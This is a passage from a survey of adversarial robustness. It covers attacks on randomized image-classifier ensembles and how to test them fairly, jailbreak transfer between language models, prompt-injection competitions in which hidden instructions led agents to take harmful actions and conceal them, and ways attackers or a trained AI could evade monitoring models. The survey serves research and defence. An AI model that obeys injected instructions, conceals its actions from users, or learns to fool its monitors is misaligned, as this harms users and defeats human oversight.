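Averaging works well when randomness is the only obstacle. The third row of the table shows that it is hardly necessary for PGD when the members are alike. Each gradient came from a randomly chosen network, but the resulting images fooled all three. Boytsov and colleagues then built ensembles from a ResNet-152, a wide ResNet and a vision transformer, with adversarial training and no front ends. When the members had trained at 2/255, ensemble accuracy was 64% under ordinary PGD and 29% under AutoAttack with averaging. Individual members averaged 30% under PGD.

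A single change can't fool more members, on average, than separate attacks tailored to each one, so a random ensemble can't truly be weaker than its average member. If the three architectures had failed under different changes, the ensemble would have scored well above 30%. It scored 29%, with a margin of error of five points, which suggests that one change could fool nearly all the vulnerable members despite their different architectures.

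### Masked gradients and shared weaknesses

These failures explain both why the first test gave a high score and why a better attack could give such a low one.

The error-correcting codes, CrossMax and the front ends scored highly because their gradients were masked. In each case, the researchers got past the masking by leaving out one component when they computed gradients, without changing the model they were testing. ADP scored highly mainly because the attack was too short, and the random ensembles of BAT and DVERGE networks looked strong because the attack maximised the wrong quantity.

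Members share a weakness if one change to the input within the budget fools several of them. There is direct evidence of this for EMPIR, the DVERGE networks and Boytsov and colleagues' three architectures. The evidence is weaker for ensembles that average their members' outputs, such as ADP, because an attack can succeed by making one member confident enough in a wrong answer to outweigh the others.

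Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give an exact condition for two members. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their error rates under attack, and let $P$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either member but no single change fools both. Choosing at random beats the better member if and only if $P > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$. The best choice is then to use each member half the time, which gives an error rate of

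$$\eta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - P)$$

Only $P$ measures useful diversity. Different architectures, perpendicular gradients or low transfer between members help such an ensemble only if they raise it.

Their experiments allow a rough estimate of $P$. One adversarially trained ResNet-20 kept 42.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and a random choice between two kept 44.4%. If both networks were equally robust, $P$ was about 5%, so on nearly all the images where the attacker could fool each network separately, one change was enough to fool both.

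### What a fair test must include

Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. The cases above still suggest a minimum for ensembles:

- Attack the combined answer with full knowledge of the combining rule. If the rule blocks gradients, craft the examples on a copy with plain averaging and test them on the real ensemble.
- Choose an objective that matches the rule. Raising the average loss is a poor way to attack a random choice, and sometimes a poor way to attack a vote.
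- Average gradients over any randomness, and add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.
- Run the attack where it has to succeed, such as on a model with planted adversarial examples or with an unlimited budget.
- Save the altered images and check them against the originals with a separate program.
- Compare the ensemble with its best member, with the same number of independently trained networks, and with one network that uses as much computation.

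A robustness claim for a random ensemble should also state how many attempts the attacker gets. If a change to an image fools one of two equally likely members, it has a 50% chance of working on the first try, but an attacker who can submit the image three times has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

Standard attacks remain a poor substitute for attacks designed for the ensemble. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu found that leading attacks substantially overestimate the robustness of ensembles trained to reduce transfer between members, and they propose an attack that reweights the members.

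*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents SAFER, a defence for models that keep adjusting to the images they receive. SAFER remained robust when AutoAttack replaced PGD on the surrogate model, but the paper claims robustness only to transfer attacks and leaves attackers who know the defence as an open problem.

*AdROD* (2026) goes further and claims robustness to adaptive attacks. Its object detector for self-driving cars uses an ensemble of ten generated models. The attacker optimises a printed patch on a surrogate ensemble to hide an object from the detector. The patches worked on the base model but much less well on the full system. However, the attack became weaker when the surrogate ensemble grew from two models to ten, the number in the real system. More surrogates normally help an attacker, so the larger attack may not have converged.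 An independent test would be useful before anyone relies on the result.

### Which gains have survived

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) report the clearest gain that survives attacks designed for the ensemble. Their method, BARRE, trains networks one after another on adversarial examples crafted against the ensemble so far, including the network being trained. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ARC attack, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Each ensemble picks one of its networks at random. The ensembles in the first two rows have five networks, and the one in the last row has four.

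| Architecture | One adversarially trained network | Independently trained members | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

The ensembles gain three to five points over a single network without losing clean accuracy. Most of the gain comes from training several networks from different random starts. Training them to complement each other adds between 0.3 and 1.6 points. In theory, the gain could be much larger, because five members that each fail on 58% of images could together fail only 11.6% of the time if their weaknesses never overlapped. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed both the defence and the attack, ARC, which they proved reliable only for linear classifiers, so a better attack might reduce these gains.

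Error-correcting codes may also help. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) tested a modified architecture with adaptive attacks. They found it more robust than ordinary ensembles of convolutional networks, and adversarial training designed for the codes improved it further. CEAR's certified gains over a single smoothed network hold against adaptive attacks by construction, but only for small input changes.

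Even when an ensemble's gain survives, a single network may match it with similar computation. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that four ResNet-20s, trained together by an earlier method and averaged, kept 46.3% accuracy under attack and needed 324 million operations per image. One adversarially trained MobileNetV1 kept 46.2%, needed 312 million operations and was two percentage points more accurate on clean images. Choosing randomly among four BARRE networks matched that robustness with only 81 million operations per image. However, this method was three percentage points less accurate than the MobileNetV1 on clean images and required keeping all four networks in memory.

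## Do the same distinctions hold for language models and for populations of models?

Large language models also face white-box and black-box attackers. The usual attack is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give an answer its safety training should prevent. As with image classifiers, an attacker who has the model's parameters can do anything an outsider can. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that attacks on language models are less clearly defined than attacks on image classifiers, and harder to prevent and evaluate. They add that even the problems with image classifiers remain largely unsolved.

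### No agreed budget

Language models have no agreed small perturbation budget like the 8/255 used for images. Researchers usually let the attacker write anything, because any prompt might lead to a harmful answer. They must then exclude trivial cases, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage that the attacker supplied, but there is no standard for which cases count as trivial. Two published success rates may therefore be for different problems.

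Whether an attack succeeded is also a matter of judgement. Most studies use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and Rando and colleagues list several ways this goes wrong. Some judges count anything other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. An attack that fools the target may also fool the judge. A defence that filters answers with the same judge will get a perfect score, even if it lets through harmful answers that the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, so researchers often can't repeat a test.

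Access to the parameters helps an attacker more with a language model than with a classifier. An attacker who wants harmful text can fine-tune their own copy of a language model until it stops refusing, then use that copy. Retraining their own copy of a classifier to make mistakes would gain them nothing, because the deployed copy would still work.

Automated white-box attacks on unmodified language models are weaker than those on image models. Text changes in whole words or word fragments, so gradients are a poor guide to which changes will work. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks than automated methods do. If a black-box attack on an image classifier beats a white-box one, that suggests the white-box attack is too weak. By the same reasoning, a language model that survives an automated white-box attack may not be robust.

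### Early success and later failures

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) made transfer between language models a prominent concern. Its attacks were short strings of text optimised on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), strings optimised on two such models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1.

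Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the same method on 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. They had a language model judge the answers, whereas the original study had searched them for set phrases, and they counted only the increase in harmful answers that the string caused. The average increase was zero for versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling whose developers had used preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. Strings did not reliably transfer even between the smaller and larger versions of Llama 2. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4, which its developer may have patched.

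Meade and colleagues describe the preference-trained models as extremely hard to jailbreak, but their white-box attack was weak. Strings optimised directly on the larger Llama 2 raised its rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. They accept that transferable strings may exist for these models, and say only that the method does not find them reliably.

Newer attacks transfer at moderate rates. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, puts the highest average transfer rate among the attacks it compares at about 43%. *JailBound* (2026) gives rates for attacks optimised only on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, and averaged over two sets of requests:

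| Target | Access | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 41.2% |
| Gemma 3 9B | Open | 43.9% |

The closed models resisted better, but the attacks still worked on between a fifth and just over a third of requests.

### Attacks on robust models carry over to weaker ones

Two public competitions provide much larger samples of attacks written by people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models acting as tool-using agents, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers then ran selected attacks on the other models. Attacks that had broken the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses.

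Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a later competition with 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. Participants hid instructions in material an agent would read, such as an email or web page. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it from the user in its reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

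The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between 25% and 64% of them worked on more vulnerable models.

Attacks don't always work twice, even on the same model. When the organisers repeated attacks on the Claude or GPT model they were found on, at least half succeeded. The attacks found on Claude Opus 4.5 therefore lost little of their success rate when used on other models. Attacks found on other models rarely worked on Claude Opus 4.5. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks (2.5%) broke it, and at least 22 of those had been found on Claude Opus 4.5 itself. That leaves at most about 45 of the 2,635 attacks found on other models, or 1.7%.

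Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses. Selection also explains some of the pattern, because only an unusually strong attack can break the most robust model. Participants could also adapt a successful attack for use on another model, which inflates transfer. But automated attacks show the same asymmetry. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* that strings optimised on Llama 3.2 worked better on the less robust Qwen 2.5 than the other way round. Attacks crafted on undefended image classifiers also rarely fool adversarially trained ones.

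### Similar models share weaknesses

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether models that process ordinary text similarly are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They ran 10,329 adversarial prompts on 20 open models and compared all 380 pairs. To measure similarity, they gave both models in a pair 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others that each model represented most similarly to it. The score is the number of these neighbours the two models share, divided by the number on either list. If 50 of the 100 match, the score is 50/150, or 0.33.

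A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar. All highly similar pairs shared weaknesses, as did some dissimilar pairs.

Angell and colleagues then made models more alike through distillation, training student models only on their teachers' answers to harmless requests. In the largest of three cases, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per hundred to 59. After distillation, jailbreaks crafted on the student worked better on the teacher in all three cases. Training on harmless answers alone can therefore make a student a better surrogate for its teacher.

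### Image attacks on models that also read text

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so an attacker might jailbreak them with an altered image. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Every optimised image worked on the model it was made for, but almost none worked on any other, even when the two models shared a vision or language component. Images optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no models outside the set.

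Attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. When models had identical starting weights and overlapping training data, a picture made to attack one raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Attacking eight close relatives of a target brought the target's score near the maximum. However, no picture transferred to a relative trained in two stages instead of one.

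*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failures to where an attack enters the model. Models trained on similar data learn similar responses to the same text, but they may arrange their internal representations differently. Many vision-language models convert a picture into internal vectors before the language component uses it, so an altered picture acts like a direct change to those representations.

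They illustrate this with two networks that compute exactly the same function, where the second network's internal representation is a random rotation of the first's. Any attack on the shared input does the same harm to both. If an attack instead changes the first network's $H$-dimensional representation as damagingly as possible, the same change to the second network does a fraction of the harm whose typical size is

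$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

If two networks have gradients of equal size pointing in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a small change optimised against the first has, on average, about 1.2% as much effect on the second, and half the time it helps the second network. In experiments, text attacks optimised on two vision-language models succeeded on between 0% and 100% of requests when transferred to 14 others, and did better on models with the same language component. Image attacks transferred only between models with closely aligned representations.

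This barrier may not last. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents image jailbreaks that do transfer, and attributes the earlier failures to images that fitted the surrogate too closely. Transfer may also depend on the attacker's goal. Liu and colleagues had already made commercial chat models misdescribe altered photographs, which is a different goal from getting them to answer harmful requests.

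### Counting the inputs that compromise a pool

Transfer rates describe pairs of models. An attacker who faces many deployed models may care more about how few inputs will compromise most of them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call their measure of this Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR). For a pool of $M$ models, let $C(x')$ be the set of models that an altered input $x'$ fools. The measure at coverage $1-\delta$ is

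$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\,\min_V \Big\{ |V| \;:\; \Big|\bigcup_{x' \in V} C(x')\Big| \ge (1-\delta)\,M \Big\}$$

where $V$ is a set of permitted inputs. In words, it is the fewest inputs that together fool the required share of the pool, divided by the size of the pool. If no set of inputs reaches that share, the measure is 1.

Suppose a pool has ten models. One input fools six of them, a second fools three more, and no single input fools nine. An attacker then needs two inputs to reach 90% coverage, so the measure is 2/10, or 0.2. If one input fools nine models, the measure is 0.1. If every input fools only one model, the attacker needs nine inputs and the measure is 0.9. In all three cases an attacker can fool the same nine models one at a time, so testing each model separately would not distinguish the pools.

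The measure's lowest possible value is $1/M$, so values for pools of different sizes are hard to compare. It also rises when individual models are hard to fool. At 90% coverage, two unbreakable models in a pool of ten raise it to 1, even if the other eight are identical.

Finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a greedy estimate:

1. Search for one input that fools as many models in the pool as possible.
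2. Remove the models it fools.
3. Search for an input that fools as many of the remaining models as possible, and repeat until the required share has fallen.
4. Divide the number of inputs by the size of the original pool.

The greedy method can use more inputs than necessary. Suppose one input fools models 1 to 4 of a pool of six, a second fools 1, 2 and 5, and a third fools 3, 4 and 6. The second and third together fool all six models, but the greedy method starts with the first because it fools the most models, and then needs both of the others. The estimate is therefore 0.5 (three inputs for six models), while the true value is 0.33 (two inputs for six models).

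Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove a limit on this error. If every search finds an input that fools at least $\alpha$ times as many models as the best input would, the estimate is at most $1 + (\ln \tau)/\alpha$ times the true value, where $\tau$ is the number of models to cover. For nine models and perfect searches ($\alpha = 1$), the limit is 3.2 times the true value. Nobody can observe $\alpha$ in practice, so a high estimate may mean only that the attack was weak.

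### Digit classifiers and a shared teacher

In the MNIST comparison described earlier, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also tested a medium-diversity pool, which varied the training but not the architecture. The high-diversity pool, which varied both, had a substantially higher SAR at a perturbation budget of 0.05 of the brightness range, and its SAR remained higher at larger budgets. Only the high-diversity pool included convolutional networks, so some of the difference may arise because those networks are individually harder to fool.

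Training the varied classifiers on one teacher's labels lowered their SAR, although individual models were about as easy to attack as before. Different architectures evidently don't prevent models from sharing weaknesses if they all learn from the same teacher.

### Language models with shared teachers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then distilled pools of language models on answers from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and later on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. The medium pool had five Qwen models and one Llama model, and the large pool had eight models from five developers. They used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set.

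Multiplying the reported SAR figures by pool size gives the average number of inputs per request. The table shows how many inputs it took to compromise a majority of each pool (four of six, or five of eight) and the whole pool.

| Pool and coverage | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After both teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, majority | 1.62 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| Medium, all six | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
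| Large, majority | 2.72 | 1.90 | 1.80 |
| Large, all eight | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

The majority figures show how a vote among these models would fare. In the medium pool, an average of 1.08 means one input was enough for more than nine in ten requests. The large pool, which had more developers, still needed nearly two inputs on average after both rounds of distillation.

Distillation on DeepSeek-R1 weakened another pool of ten small language models more than it weakened the individual models. SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness (one minus the attack success rate) fell by 5.3%. The fall in SAR also became significant earlier in training than the fall in individual robustness.

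Sharing a teacher may not have caused the whole decline. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals whatever the source of the data, and the measure counts a model as compromised if it already answers the unmodified harmful request. The models in the medium pool also started as base models without safety training, and some may have escaped at first because they followed instructions poorly. Giving each model a different teacher, with the same amount of training, would separate these effects from shared weaknesses.

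### Is it enough to keep the weights secret?

Writers on AI safety generally agree that a model's parameters, or weights, are worth keeping secret, since anyone who has them can fine-tune the refusals away. They disagree about whether secrecy and control over who may query the model are enough when outsiders can still jailbreak it.

The case for restricted access is that a company can watch what an outsider does. It can run several monitoring models on every query, send the most suspicious queries to human reviewers, and ban users before they learn which disguises work. Such monitors need not be very reliable if serious misuse takes many queries. Suppose a dangerous project needs 100 queries and the monitors catch each with a probability of only 5%. The chance of catching the user at least once is

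$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 99.4\%$$

Companies can also remove dangerous knowledge from the training data and reserve specialist models for users whose identities they have checked. Some transfer results support this side, since attacks found on the weakest models almost never worked on the most robust closed ones.

Critics reply that the monitors are also machine-learning models and may have weaknesses. The calculation above assumes that each query gives the monitors an independent chance to catch the user. If one disguise works for a whole project, the monitors may miss all 100 queries, and the chance of catching the user could be as low as 5%. Even with independent chances, if 200 people tried, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 70%. Defenders of monitoring answer that a company would notice the first few cases and could then tighten its review or shut down the service.

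The competitions also show that attacks can succeed without access to the weights. In the 2025 contest, participants got most agents to break their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. But the organisers invited those attempts and gave immediate feedback, whereas a company that bans suspicious users would try to prevent both. The contests therefore show that the models are vulnerable, but they don't test how well a company could stop someone from probing them.

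Distillation is a more direct threat to secrecy, because an attacker can collect harmless answers without arousing suspicion and use them to train a surrogate. Angell and colleagues conclude that safeguards trained into a model's weights will remain vulnerable to this, and recommend external classifiers that a company can audit and update separately. They tested only open models as teachers, so it is uncertain how much a surrogate would help an attack on a closed commercial model. An attacker might also be able to use public models that other people have already distilled from a closed one.

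The argument changes when the attacker is an AI system. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI use helper models to grade or check a more capable one. During training, the stronger system may receive a helper's scores on a huge number of answers, which amounts to a very long query-based attack. Hiding the helper's weights does little to prevent this. A helper that only inspects the finished system gives that system far less feedback to exploit, but some pressure to fool the helper returns if developers keep changing the system until it passes.
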